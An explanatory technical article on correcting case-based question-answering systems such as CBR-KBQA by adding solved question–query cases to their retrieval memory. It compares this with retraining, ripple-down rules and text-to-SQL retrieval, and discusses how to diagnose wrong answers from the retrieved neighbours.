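# Correcting a question-answering model by adding cases to its retrieval memory

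## How a question-answering system with a case memory works, and why one would correct it there

A case-based question-answering system answers new questions by looking up similar ones it already has solutions for. It keeps these in a searchable store called the case memory. Each case consists of a problem and its solution, here usually a question in ordinary language and the database query that answers it. When a new question arrives, a component called the retriever finds the most similar cases. A language model, called the reuse module, then uses the question and those cases to write a new query, and the database returns the answer.

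When a program like this answers wrongly, its maintainer can train the model further. Alternatively, the maintainer can leave the model unchanged, read the cases that the retriever found, work out what was missing, and add a solved example that supplies it. In *Case-based Reasoning for Natural Language Queries over Knowledge Bases*, Das, Zaheer and colleagues (2021) argued for adding an example, and built CBR-KBQA to show that this could work. They called such a repair a point fix, meaning a correction that targets one wrong answer, or one kind of wrong answer, and needs no retraining.

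### Weights, embeddings, databases and queries

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation that turns one piece of text into another. The calculation uses millions or billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them slightly, example after example, until the output is close to what the trainers want. Fine-tuning is further training of a working model on new examples. What a model learns this way is spread over many weights, so when one answer is wrong, there is no obvious single number to change. Researchers call this kind of knowledge parametric. Nonparametric knowledge is held in stored examples that the program looks up while answering, and a maintainer can add or delete those examples one at a time.

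To find similar questions the program needs a measure of similarity, and it gets one from embeddings. An encoder, itself a neural network, converts each question into a list of several hundred numbers, its embedding. After suitable training, the embeddings of similar questions point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings q and c:

sim(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

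The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The retriever scores the stored questions against the new one and returns the k best, called the nearest neighbours; Das and colleagues used k = 20. Adding a case therefore takes one pass through the encoder and an update to the search index. The encoder's weights don't change, so the new case's vector, and which questions retrieve it, depend on training done before the case was written.

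The facts are stored elsewhere, in a knowledge base, which is a database of entities joined by named relations. A single fact has three parts, for example a particular school, the relation "educational_institution.colors", and the colour crimson. Das and colleagues worked with Freebase, which held over 45 million entities and 3 billion facts. To retrieve facts, a program needs a logical form, which is a formal query that the database can execute, written in a language such as SPARQL or SQL. A SPARQL query lists conditions in the same three-part structure as the facts, with variables such as ?x for the unknowns. The database returns every value of ?x that satisfies all the conditions.

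A case in this setting holds a question and its query, not an answer to look up. CBR-KBQA retrieves similar questions and uses their queries as a pattern for the new query. Das and colleagues contrast this with systems that retrieve paragraphs of text that may contain the answer.

### Case-based reasoning

The general method, case-based reasoning, is decades older than the language models in these systems. Kolodner (1992), in *An Introduction to Case-Based Reasoning*, defined it as using old experience to understand and solve new problems, and included as examples a lawyer who argues from precedent and a labour mediator looking for a fair settlement. The method grew out of Roger Schank's theory of dynamic memory, published in a 1982 book, in which much of learning depends on one episode bringing another to mind. Janet Kolodner, a member of Schank's group at Yale, built a system called CYRUS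 on that theory. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, describe CYRUS as the first system that might be called a case-based reasoner.

CYRUS was a question-answering system whose memory stored information about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. In *Retrieving Information from an Episodic Memory*, Schank and Kolodner modelled the organisation of this memory on human memory and also proposed it as a new approach to intelligent databases.

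Aamodt and Plaza described the method as a cycle of four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise, retain. In one of their examples, a patient reminds a physician of another patient from two weeks earlier (retrieve). The similarity should be in the symptoms rather than in something irrelevant, such as hair colour. The physician uses the earlier diagnosis and treatment to choose the new ones (reuse). In the full cycle, the proposed solution is then tested in the real world or by a teacher, and repaired if it fails (revise). Whatever seems useful for later goes into memory, as a new case or as a change to an old one (retain).

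Correction was part of this scheme from the start. When an attempt fails, a system built to Aamodt and Plaza's design identifies the reason and stores it to avoid repeating the mistake. David Leake's *CBR in Context* likewise describes a reasoner that learns to use past successes and avoid past failures. One reason Aamodt and Plaza gave for keeping concrete cases is that storing an experience is usually easier than generalising from it.

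Early systems had difficulty judging which cases were similar. Some, including CYRUS, matched cases largely on surface features. Others looked for deeper similarities, which required extensive background knowledge to explain why two cases matched. Das and colleagues used neural networks for the retrieve and reuse steps. Their revise step is also automatic: it replaces relations that the database lacks for a given entity with similar ones that it has. For the retain step, they point to training, which stores what the modules have learned in their weights. New cases enter the memory only when someone adds them, so an expert who makes a point fix performs the retain step by hand.

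### Ripple-down rules

Another tradition of correction by example grew out of rule-based systems in medical laboratories. The expert systems of the 1980s used if-then rules meant to capture what a specialist knew, and they were hard to maintain because a rule that repairs one conclusion can spoil another. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) traces the Ripple Down Rules method to the frustration of the people who maintained one such system, Garvan ES1, which added clinical comments to patients' biochemistry reports at the Garvan Institute in Sydney. Paul Compton and R. Jansen, who proposed the method, held that experts never really explain how they reach a conclusion but justify it for the case in front of them, so a system should acquire its knowledge one case at a time.

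Richards explains the mechanism with animals. Suppose the system has a rule that an animal that croaks is a frog, and stores with it the particular frog that prompted the rule. Given a toad that croaks, the system concludes that it is a frog. The expert overrules this and picks a feature that distinguishes the toad from the stored frog, such as short back legs. The system leaves the frog rule unchanged but attaches an exception to it, under which a croaking animal with short back legs is a toad. It stores the toad with the new rule as its "cornerstone case", for comparison the next time someone needs an exception there. The expert thus adds a rule, and the misjudged case supplies its context and later serves as a test. Compton and Jansen re-checked all the cornerstone cases after every change to see whether the addition had corrupted anything.

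UNSW's *Ripple Down Rules*, a page taken from Compton's website, gives the aims: a correction should be simple and rapid, it should not degrade what the system could already do, and it should get no harder as the system grows. Laboratories have put this to a long practical trial. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* describes PEIRS, in routine use at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995, for which a chemical pathology registrar wrote about 2,000 rules. Customers of a later company, Pacific Knowledge Systems, had over 800 knowledge bases in use, the largest with about 16,000 rules, and a pathologist typically needed a minute or two to add one. For a knowledge base that reached 3,000 rules over eight years, rule-writing took about 28 hours in the first year and around ten or fewer in later years. (Many of these figures come from the company itself, in which Compton has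 a small shareholding.)

Dat Quoc Nguyen, Dai Quoc Nguyen and Son Bao Pham applied the method to question answering in *Ripple Down Rules for Question Answering* (2014). Their rules turn English and Vietnamese questions into an intermediate form of query, and the exception structure controls how the rules interact.

Adding a case to a retrieval memory resembles adding an exception to a ripple-down rule. The exception has an explicit condition, so anyone can see which inputs it will apply to. A case has no condition, so which inputs it affects depends on similarity scores and on what the reuse module does with it.

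### A question about a school's colours

Das and colleagues illustrate the point fix with a test question that asks for the colours of the school where Donald Stanley Marshall is a graduate student. CBR-KBQA wrote a query with three conditions, one of which was wrong.

| Condition | Meaning | First query | Query after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| `?c educational_institution.students_graduates ?k` | school ?c has a student record ?k | present | present |
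| `?k education.student` Marshall | the record ?k is Marshall's | present | present |
| `?c educational_institution.mascot ?x` | ?x is the school's mascot | present | absent |
| `?c educational_institution.colors ?x` | ?x is one of the school's colours | absent | present |

The first query identifies the right school through the right relations but then retrieves its mascot instead of its colours. The error arose because none of the training questions, which also served as the case memory, used the relation "educational_institution.colors". The reuse module writes its queries largely by copying relations from the retrieved cases. It had no colour relation to copy, so it presumably used the mascot relation as the closest available.

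To fix this, the expert added a single case, whose question asks about the colours of the Worcester Warriors. Its query has one condition, which links that entity to ?x through the missing relation. Das and colleagues call this a simple case because the query contains only one relation. Once the case was in the index, the retriever found it for the Marshall question. The new query kept the first two conditions and used the colour relation in the third. The database returned crimson, the correct answer, without any change to the weights in the retriever or the reuse module.

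The added case doesn't mention Marshall, crimson or graduate students. It is a simple case, which supplies only the missing relation. The expert could instead have stored the failed question with the correct query, which would have been closer to Aamodt and Plaza's retain step, where a repaired case goes back into memory. A simple case is quicker to write, and a single one might repair colour questions about many schools, but the reuse module must still combine the new relation with whatever else the question needs.

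### The argument for correcting the memory

Das and colleagues mention in passing most of their reasons for adding cases rather than retraining the model, but they do not present them as steps. Arranged that way, their argument is as follows.

Premise 1: When the system answers wrongly, the retrieved neighbours show what went wrong.

Premise 2: Someone can write a case that supplies what was missing, and adding it corrects the answer.

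Premise 3: The new case changes the related answers that it should change, and no others.

Premise 4: Once the retriever has returned the case, the model follows it.

Premise 5: Changing the weights costs more, and damages other answers.

Premise 6: All this stays true as corrections accumulate.

Conclusion: A maintainer who finds a wrong answer should correct the case memory and leave the weights alone.

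Das and colleagues call the property in premise 1 interpretability and the one in premise 2 controllability. They have in mind a company that keeps adding tables to its database, so that people ask about new relations before any training example covers them. A user looks through the neighbours of a failed question, sees that none contains the relation it needs, and writes a few cases that do. The evidence in premise 1 can therefore be that a relation is missing from the neighbours, as it was with the school's colours. For premise 2, the user has to know the database's exact name for the relation, because the query in the new case must use it.

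Premise 3 needs some vocabulary. The scope of a correction is the set of questions whose right answer the correction affects. For the Worcester case the scope would take in questions about the colours of other schools, however people word them, and would leave out questions about mascots. Write S for the scope, Q for all the questions under test, f(q) for the system's answer before the correction, f′(q) for its answer afterwards, and a(q) for the answer that the correction requires. Then:

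edit success = the share of questions q in S for which f′(q) = a(q)

drawdown = the share of questions q in Q but outside S for which f′(q) ≠ f(q)

The approach assumes that edit success will be high and drawdown close to zero. Edit success would be low if a correction fixed only the Marshall question, and drawdown would be high if it made the system answer questions about mascots with colours.

Das and colleagues note that for a point fix to work, the retriever has to find the new relation and the reuse module has to copy it, with no training on that relation. Premise 4 is a claim about only the copying, that is, how a model behaves when it has been given the right case, whatever its weights would have produced without that case.

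The argument needs premise 5, the comparison with retraining, because the first four premises, if true, establish only that adding a case works. A maintainer might still prefer to fine-tune if that worked as well for the same effort. Das and colleagues argue that retraining is slow and laborious and can cause catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities or knowledge from training on something new.

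Premise 6 extends the claim from one repair to years of repairs. UNSW gives a similar, older aim for ripple-down rules, that the thousandth correction should be no harder to make than the first. In a case memory, the premise also requires earlier corrections to keep working after each new case is added, even though the new case competes with all the others for a place among the k nearest neighbours.

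## What a case contains, and how retrieved cases become an answer

Each case in CBR-KBQA pairs a question q with the logical form ℓ that answers it, so the case memory is a list of pairs:

D = {(q₁, ℓ₁), (q₂, ℓ₂), …, (q_N, ℓ_N)}

At the start, this list is the training set. Das and colleagues wrote their queries in SPARQL, but they regard SQL and the other common query languages as interchangeable with it, so the definition doesn't depend on the language used. Getting the answer to q₁ requires running the query ℓ₁.

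### How a case differs from other stored things

Plenty of question-answering systems look something up before they answer, and often it isn't a case. Take the question about the colours of Donald Stanley Marshall's school. Five kinds of store might each hold something that helps with it:

| Store | A helpful entry | What the entry supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Case memory | a question about the Worcester Warriors' colours, with its query | the relation to ask for |
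| Document collection | a paragraph about the school that mentions crimson | text containing the answer |
| Knowledge base | the school, `educational_institution.colors`, crimson | the fact itself |
| Answer cache | the Marshall question, with "crimson" | a ready-made answer |
| Nearest-neighbour language model | a vector for "the school's colour is", with "crimson" | a likely next word |

In retrieval-augmented generation, a retriever finds relevant paragraphs in a document collection and a language model composes an answer from them, so a maintainer corrects the system by changing the text. Das and colleagues discuss a cruder approach, an answer cache by Patrick Lewis and others that finds the most similar training question and returns its stored answer. This works if someone has already asked the same question in other words, but otherwise the cache returns the answer to a different question.

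The nearest-neighbour language model is easy to mistake for a case memory, because it too has a searchable store and weights that stay fixed. Khandelwal and colleagues described it in *Generalization through Memorization* (2019). It works one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token in a body of text, the store holds a vector that encodes the words before it, paired with the token itself. *Neuro-Symbolic Language Modeling with Automaton-augmented Retrieval* (2022) gives an entry whose stored token is "president". To predict the token w that follows a context c, the program finds the stored vectors nearest to c and lets their tokens vote, with closer ones counting for more. It then mixes the result with the language model's own prediction:

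p(w | c) = λ p_kNN(w | c) + (1 − λ) p_LM(w | c)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the store gets. The search runs again for every token, and the store needs about as many entries as the text has tokens. *Efficient Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2021) estimates that a text of 100 million tokens could need 200 gigabytes. WebQSP, one of the benchmarks for CBR-KBQA, has 2,798 training questions, whose vectors would fit in less than 10 megabytes. A bigger problem than size for a maintainer is that a token entry contains no solution to read and check, and changing one answer could mean adding an entry for each token in it.

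A question paired with a query, by contrast, shows how to query the database, including what the database calls the relation, but adds no facts to it. If Freebase had held no colour for Marshall's school, the Worcester case could still have led CBR-KBQA to the right query, but the query would have returned nothing. If Freebase had held the wrong colour, the system would have reported it. So before writing a case, a maintainer should run the correct query by hand to check that the database can answer it. If the school later adopts new colours and someone updates the database, the case needs no change, whereas a cached answer would be wrong.

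### Retrieving by relation

Before CBR-KBQA retrieves anything, an entity linker identifies the database entities mentioned in the question. The program then writes each entity's identifier after its name, so a question about what Jamaican people speak also contains m.03_r3, Freebase's code for Jamaica. On WebQSP, whose questions come from Google's search suggestions, the linker found 82% of the entities, and 76% of its links were correct.

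The retriever uses RoBERTa-base, a general-purpose text model, to encode each question as a vector. Das and colleagues wanted the vectors to reflect what a question asks for more than whom it asks about. The vector for "Who is Justin Bieber's brother?" should be closer to the one for "Who is Rihanna's brother?" than to the one for "Who is Justin Bieber's father?". So during training they randomly replaced entity names with a blank, half the time on WebQSP.

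*CBR-iKB* (Thai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how masking prevents retrieval from matching questions on a shared name. When the question is which country Amsterdam is in and the name is left in, the nearest neighbours are questions about what people go to Amsterdam for and where Amsterdam, Ohio, is. With the name masked, they are questions about which countries Vatican City and Grand Bahama are in.

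Masking doesn't tell the encoder which questions belong together. For that, Das and colleagues used the queries, which the training set already contained. Write R_i for the set of relations in the query of question i. The weight of a pair of questions is the F1 overlap of their relations:

w_ij = 2 |R_i ∩ R_j| / (|R_i| + |R_j|)

The correct query for the Marshall question has three relations and the Worcester query has one, which they share. Had both been training questions, the weight of the pair would have been 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.5. Two queries with the same relations get a weight of 1, and two with none in common get 0. The training loss is

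L = − Σ_{i,j} w_ij log [ exp(sim(q_i, q_j)) / Σ_m exp(sim(q_i, q_m)) ]

The fraction is large when question j is more similar to i than the other questions m in the same training batch are. Training lowers L by raising this fraction for pairs that share many relations, so nobody has to label questions as similar or dissimilar. A pair with no shared relation has weight zero and appears only in the denominator, so training lowers its similarity.

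The weight ignores how a query joins its relations, so it treats two queries with the same relations in different arrangements as identical. Even without this training, RoBERTa retrieved cases that contained 86.6% of the relations WebQSP questions needed. Training raised this to 90.4%.

### A small example of retrieval

Suppose that embeddings had two dimensions, that the Marshall question had the vector (4, 3), and that the memory held four cases. A maintainer adds a fifth, the Worcester case, with the vector (12, 5). Its similarity to the Marshall question is

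(4 × 12 + 3 × 5) / (5 × 13) = 63 / 65 ≈ 0.969

where 5 and 13 are the lengths of the two vectors. The table gives all the similarities, and also those for an unrelated question, "What is Yale's mascot?", with the vector (3, 4). The vectors are invented.

| Stored question | Vector | Similarity to the Marshall question | Similarity to the Yale question |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is Duke University's mascot? | (3, 4) | 0.960 | 1.000 |
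| Where was Marie Curie a student? | (24, 7) | 0.936 | 0.800 |
| Which city is Duke University in? | (7, 24) | 0.800 | 0.936 |
| Who is Rihanna's brother? | (−3, 4) | 0.000 | 0.280 |
| New: What are the Worcester Warriors' colours? | (12, 5) | 0.969 | 0.862 |

Suppose k is 2. Before the maintainer adds the Worcester case, the neighbours of the Marshall question are the mascot case and the Curie case. Afterwards, they are the Worcester case and the mascot case. The Worcester case supplies one missing relation, but it displaces the Curie case, which contained the two relations that lead from a person to a school. The Marshall query needs those relations too.

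With k = 3 the problem goes away, since the Worcester, mascot and Curie cases are all retrieved. But a larger k also means that the new case is retrieved for more questions. At k = 2 the Yale question has the same neighbours, the two Duke cases, before and after the addition. At k = 3 the Worcester case replaces the Curie case in third place, so the reuse module now receives a colour query along with the Yale question, which is about a mascot. Whether the answer changes depends on the reuse module. Das and colleagues chose k = 20 after finding that accuracy rose with the number of cases up to that point.

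### Writing the query

The reuse module takes the new question and all 20 cases, each a question with its SPARQL query, as one long input. BART and T5, the usual models for such work in 2021, accepted only 512 tokens, too few for this input. Their memory use grows with the square of the input length because every token attends to every other. Das and colleagues instead used BigBird, whose memory use grows in proportion to the length because most tokens attend only to their neighbours and only a few attend to every token.

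The module needs many cases because no single case has to contain the whole solution. An earlier method, retrieve-and-edit, adapted a single retrieved example, and Das and colleagues doubted that it could handle questions whose parts come from several places. They tested this ability on ComplexWebQuestions, a benchmark of longer questions built from WebQSP. In its test set, 639 questions needed a combination of relations that no training query contained. CBR-KBQA answered 270 of them correctly, while T5-11B, a far larger model without cases, answered 205. CBR-KBQA did clearly better but still got 58% wrong, which matters because a point fix with a simple case relies on this kind of combination.

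The training loss for the reuse module has two terms:

L = L_CE(f(q, D_q), ℓ_q) + λ_T KLD(σ, σ′)

Here f is the model, D_q the set of retrieved cases and ℓ_q the correct query. The cross-entropy L_CE is low when the model gives each token of the correct query a high probability. The second term compares two sets of probabilities for the next token: σ, which the model produces with the cases in its input, and σ′, which it produces from the question alone. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is

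KLD(σ, σ′) = Σ_w σ(w) log [ σ(w) / σ′(w) ]

The penalty is zero when the model's predictions with and without cases agree, and it grows as they diverge. Suppose that without cases the model gives the colour relation a probability of 0.2 and the mascot relation 0.8. If the cases change these to 0.3 and 0.7, the penalty is about 0.03; if they change them to 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 1.15. Das and colleagues set λ_T, the penalty's weight, to 1.

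The term thus keeps the model's output close to what it would write without cases, even though the system is designed to use them. Das and colleagues present it as a way to stabilise training, and found it worked better than starting from a model that had learned the task without cases. On WebQSP, accuracy was 69.9% with the term, 68.1% without it, and 67.2% for a model that never saw cases.

All three figures are close together, presumably because the memory held the same questions that had trained the weights, so the cases seldom added anything new. A point fix, by contrast, works only if the model's output differs greatly from what it would be without cases. The penalty discourages such large changes, but the school-colours repair shows that the model could still make one.

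### Revising the query

For a question about when Kaley Cuoco joined the series *Charmed*, CBR-KBQA's draft query used a relation that belongs to television characters. Cuoco is an actor, so the query found nothing. The revise step replaced that relation with the most similar one around her entry in Freebase, which was the correct relation for an actor's starring roles.

Similarity here comes from TransE, which learns vectors for a knowledge base's entities and relations from its facts alone, so that relations with similar roles get similar vectors. Das and colleagues also tried comparing the relations' names with RoBERTa. TransE did better, though both raised accuracy on WebQSP only slightly, from 69.43% to 70.00% with TransE and to 69.49% with RoBERTa.

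The revise step replaces individual relations but doesn't change the query's structure, so it can't fix errors such as a missing condition. For example, one question was which political leader runs the country that uses the Panamanian balboa. The draft query used the relation for a currency formerly used, and the revise step correctly replaced it with the relation for a current currency. But the draft also lacked a condition on the office held, so the revised query returned two people instead of one.

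A more basic limit is that automatic revision doesn't change a wrong relation if the database holds that relation for the entity, because the relation aligns with itself. The mascot condition in the Marshall query was valid and returned a result, so revision left it unchanged. Correcting such an error takes someone who knows what the question meant.

### Cases without queries

Writing a query for every training question takes a lot of work, which Das and colleagues name as a limitation of their method. Each case in CBR-iKB holds a vector for the masked question and, instead of a hand-written query, a set of relation chains. A chain is a series of relations leading from the entity in the question to the answer. The program finds the chains itself by collecting the shortest paths in the knowledge base between the entity in a question and the known answer. Some of these paths connect the two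 by accident, so the program tests each chain on its own question and on similar ones, and discards the chains that score badly.

Thai and colleagues designed this system for knowledge bases with missing facts. Given a new question, it follows the chains taken from the nearest neighbours, and each chain counts as a vote for the entities it reaches. A step scores 1 if the knowledge base holds the fact. If not, the step can still get a lower score from a model that predicts missing facts or one that extracts relations from text. If the fact about a team's head coach is missing, another chain or a sentence in Wikipedia may lead to the coach.

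Thai and colleagues tested CBR-iKB on WebQSP questions, and for about half of them deleted facts that the known solution used. CBR-iKB's top answer was still right 70.0% of the time, against 47.7% for TransferNet, the best of the other systems. Without text, CBR-iKB scored 61.7%. It therefore replaced the missing facts with other facts, predictions and documents, and still took only the route from the cases.

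CBR-iKB also assumes that some similar question has already used the whole chain of relations, so the Worcester case, which has only one relation, would not be enough for the Marshall question.

Thai, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Reading Comprehension using Case-based Reasoning*, did away with the database. Their system, CBR-MRC, receives a question and a passage and has to pick out the words in the passage that answer it. A case holds a question, its correct answers and the passage they came from. For "Who invented the computer?" the retriever finds a masked match such as "Who is the inventor of the telephone?", whose passage credits Graham Bell with a patent. The system then compares each candidate phrase in the new passage with the stored answer, using embeddings that take in the surrounding words. If S is the set of candidate phrases and A_k the set of answers in the k-th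 retrieved case, it returns

â = arg max_{s ∈ S} max_k max_{a ∈ A_k} Enc(s) · Enc(a)

The answer is Charles Babbage, because "Charles Babbage is credited with inventing" resembles the Bell passage more than "mechanical computer" does. The stored answer can't be copied into the new answer, because every candidate comes from the new passage. The case only shows what an answer to this kind of question looks like in context.

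On the Natural Questions benchmark, CBR-MRC gave exactly the right words 82.1% of the time, compared with 70.6% for the best comparison model. It could also adapt to a new domain when cases were added to its memory. With examples from a relation-extraction dataset in memory and no further training, it scored 87.8%, against 82.3% for a model fine-tuned on 256 examples. On biomedical questions the two scored almost the same (62.4% and 62.5%). By F1, which gives credit for partly correct phrases, the fine-tuned model was ahead on both datasets, by ten points on the biomedical one.

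### Cases in the prompt of a general model

CBR-KBQA's reuse module needed thousands of training examples to learn how to use cases. Current language models can follow new examples in a prompt, which is called in-context learning. Thai and colleagues describe prompting with retrieved examples as a form of case-based reasoning, with in-context learning as the reuse step.

*SPARQL-LLM* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2025) describes a public system of this type, run by the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics, that answers questions over several biological databases. Its memory holds more than 1,000 human-curated pairs of questions and SPARQL queries. Smeros and colleagues argue that model-written queries are a poor substitute, because the hard part is translating what a user wants into the exact query. A language model splits each question into simpler sub-questions. For each sub-question, the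 retriever finds the 20 examples with the highest cosine similarity and puts them in the prompt of a general model, which writes the query.

The prompt also contains descriptions of up to 15 relevant classes for each concept in the question, with the relations that each class allows. CBR-KBQA could practically never use a relation that no case contained. With this prompt, the model may find such a relation in the schema, so a missing case no longer guarantees a wrong answer, and adding one may not be the only way to correct an error.

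SPARQL-LLM also has a revise step. A validator checks the draft query against the schema and returns error messages with possible replacements, and the model then rewrites the query, usually within three attempts. Unlike the TransE alignment, this step can change the query's structure. But a query can satisfy the schema and still fail to match the question, and Smeros and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that its meaning is correct.

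Text-to-SQL systems, surveyed in *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), have varied the retriever most. DAIL-SQL masks domain-specific words, as CBR-KBQA masked names, and drafts a query first so that it can look for examples whose SQL has a similar structure. DCG-SQL trains its retriever to treat an example as a good match if it makes a language model more likely to produce the correct SQL. This closes a gap in CBR-KBQA, which trained its retriever to find cases with shared relations but did not check whether the reuse module could use them.

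In *Are These Modules Worth Their Cost?*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested how much such examples help a strong model. They changed only the retrieval method and used 1,534 questions from BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark. The figures are percentages of questions for which the query returned the right result.

| Model | No examples | Similar questions | Similar masked questions | Similar SQL skeletons |
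|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.74 | 50.07 | 50.65 | 49.80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.32 | 56.06 | 56.84 | 57.11 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 59.84 | 60.43 | 61.28 | 60.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.28 | 62.58 | 63.69 | 63.49 |

Masking still helps, five years after CBR-KBQA. The gains are small, but the examples came from databases other than the one being tested. The model could learn from them how to structure a query, but not the names of the tables or columns it needed. A point fix depends mostly on those names, so these figures are weak evidence about its value.

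Cook, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning of Domain Knowledge from Human Feedback in Text-to-SQL*, used examples from the same databases. Their agent at JPMorganChase drafted a query, received feedback from a second model that stood in for a human expert, and tried again. It kept separate memories for solved question–SQL pairs, lessons from the feedback, SQL fragments that solve subtasks, and facts about the database.

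A version that planned its own retrieval was tested on the questions it had practised on. It scored 32.9% with an empty memory and 76.9% with only the solved pairs. Lessons raised this to 79.1%, subtasks to 81.3% and database facts to 81.7%. The pairs accounted for most of the gain, but the test favoured them because the memory held most of the tested questions along with their solutions.

A stored item can also be smaller than a solution. *MIRA* (2026) describes a memory of repairs, each extracted from a past correction to an SQL query. Before a repair can influence a new query, the program checks the question, the query and the database for evidence of the same error, because the new query may already be right.

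Other recent work uses the word "case" more broadly. Stocker (2026), in *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science*, built a data-science agent whose cases each contain a problem description, a solution summary, the complete code and its score. Each case is still a solved problem that someone can open and check.

In *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026), the framework instead distils past tasks into rules, background knowledge and skill templates, and puts those in the prompt. A maintainer can edit a rule, but the rule no longer includes the solved problem it came from.

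In *Case-Based Calibration of Adaptive Reasoning and Execution for LLM Tool Use* (Pang, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a case records a request, the model's reasoning, the tool it called and the outcome. The cases determine the rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. They therefore influence the model's weights, but the model never reads them when it answers. Deleting a bad case after training would not change the model's behaviour.

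## Reading the retrieved neighbours to explain a wrong answer

According to premise 1, the neighbours retrieved for a wrongly answered question show what went wrong. They did for the question about the school's colours, where no neighbour contained a colour relation and adding a case that supplied one fixed the answer. But "what went wrong" can refer to the model's input or to the cause of its answer. The list of neighbours reliably records which cases the reuse module received, because the retriever produced it. It doesn't establish that those cases caused the answer, which is true only if the model would have answered differently with other neighbours or with none.

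Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, draw the same distinction for systems that cite documents. They define a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal influence on the statement. If a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that confirms it, the citation is correct. But if the model generated the answer from its training and then attached a document that agreed, the citation is unfaithful, even though the output text is the same. Wallat and colleagues call such a citation post-rationalised.

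To conclude that no neighbour has the relation a question needs, a maintainer needs only the record and the assumption that the reuse module can't write a relation it has never seen. Concluding that the mascot case misled the model takes more evidence, because that is a causal claim.

### Where a wrong answer can start

A missing relation is only one of the faults that can lead to a wrong answer.

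| Fault | How a maintainer can find it | Would a new case repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| The linker chose the wrong entity | look up the identifiers attached to the question | no |
| The database lacks the fact | run the correct query by hand | no |
| No stored case has the needed relation | search all the stored queries for the relation's name | yes, if the model uses it |
| A stored case has the relation, but the retriever missed it | the search finds the case, but it is not among the neighbours | often, if its question resembles the failed one |
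| The retriever found the case, but the reuse module did not use it | the relation is in the neighbours but not in the new query | uncertain |

Reading the neighbours shows the maintainer only whether they contain the relation the question needs. If they don't, either no stored case has it or the retriever missed the case that does. Even with the trained retriever, about one in ten of the relations that WebQSP questions needed was missing from the neighbours. Das and colleagues found that 79 of the 1,639 test questions needed relations absent from the training set, so some of the missing relations were presumably in no stored case. To tell the two faults apart, the maintainer has to search the whole memory. If the relation is there, adding another case worded like the failed question may correct the answer to that question, but the retriever may still miss the relation when someone words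 the question differently.

Entity errors are harder to see in the neighbours, because the linker can choose the wrong entity even when the neighbours are good. On ComplexWebQuestions, only 71% of the linker's links were correct. One question asked for the mascot of the institution whose sports team is the North Dakota State Bison. The linker matched the team's name to the university's bison symbol instead of the football team. CBR-KBQA's draft query used the right relations, "sports_teams" and "mascot", but searched for a school that had the symbol as its sports team. The revise step then replaced "sports_teams" with "athletics_brand", the relation that connects the symbol to the university, and the query found the right school.

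The revised query answered this question correctly by luck, because its wrong relation made up for its wrong entity. Storing that query as a new case would give the model the wrong relation to copy for later questions about sports teams. If revision had failed, adding a case with the "sports_teams" relation would not have helped either, since the draft already had it.

The model can also miscopy a correct identifier into the query. Das and colleagues counted 621 entities in the WebQSP test set that were absent from the model's training data. CBR-KBQA copied 539 of them correctly from the question, and a model without cases copied 527. Adding cases does little to prevent this error, because the entity has to come from the question.

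Some wrong answers have several causes. For "Who is Gimli's father in The Hobbit?", the linker attached an entity to the word "father", and the draft query used it as the father's gender. The draft also used relations meant for real people and included an extra condition about the father's own parents. Revision corrected only the relation for a fictional character's parents. A maintainer who added a case with that relation might see no improvement and wrongly conclude that the relation was not at fault.

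It therefore makes sense to check the entities first, then write and run the correct query, and only then look at the neighbours. The correct query supplies the relation names to search for, and the maintainer has to know most of it anyway to write a useful case. But this means the diagnosis depends on the expert's query at least as much as on the neighbours, which premise 1 leaves out.

### Did the neighbours cause the answer?

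The main reason for doubt comes from Das and colleagues' own measurements. They varied the number of neighbours on WebQSP:

| Neighbours given to the reuse module | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67.20 |
| 1 | 68.45 |
| 10 | 69.23 |
| 20 | 69.98 |

The gap between using no neighbours and using twenty was 2.78 points, or about 46 of the 1,639 questions. On ComplexWebQuestions the gap was smaller, 65.8% against 67.1%. So a similar model without cases could answer most of the questions that CBR-KBQA answered correctly. For those questions, the neighbours displayed may have contributed nothing to the answer.

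This does not show that CBR-KBQA ignored its neighbours. The zero in the table stands for a separate model that Das and colleagues trained without cases, so it had to store everything in its weights. A model trained with cases might have come to depend on them for the same questions. The net gain of 46 answers could also result from cases repairing 100 answers and spoiling 54. To find out what the neighbours do, one has to keep the trained model and change its neighbours. The school-colours repair did this for one question, and the added case clearly mattered. The training penalty, which keeps the output close to what the model would write without cases, is another reason to expect a small effect on questions about relations that the weights already cover.

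Some systems make the contribution of each case easier to trace. CBR-MRC picks a phrase from a passage by comparing it with stored answers, and the winning score comes from one stored answer. Thai and colleagues can therefore name the case behind a prediction and say how much it contributed. Without that case, the model might still have picked the same phrase, based on the next-best case. In CBR-KBQA, all twenty cases pass through the network together, and no case has its own score.

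Asking a model which source it used is also not reliable. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a language model five passages per question and required a citation for each sentence. They then copied four words of the model's answer into a passage it had not cited and ran the question again. Asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model first cited an article on Heath Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still available.

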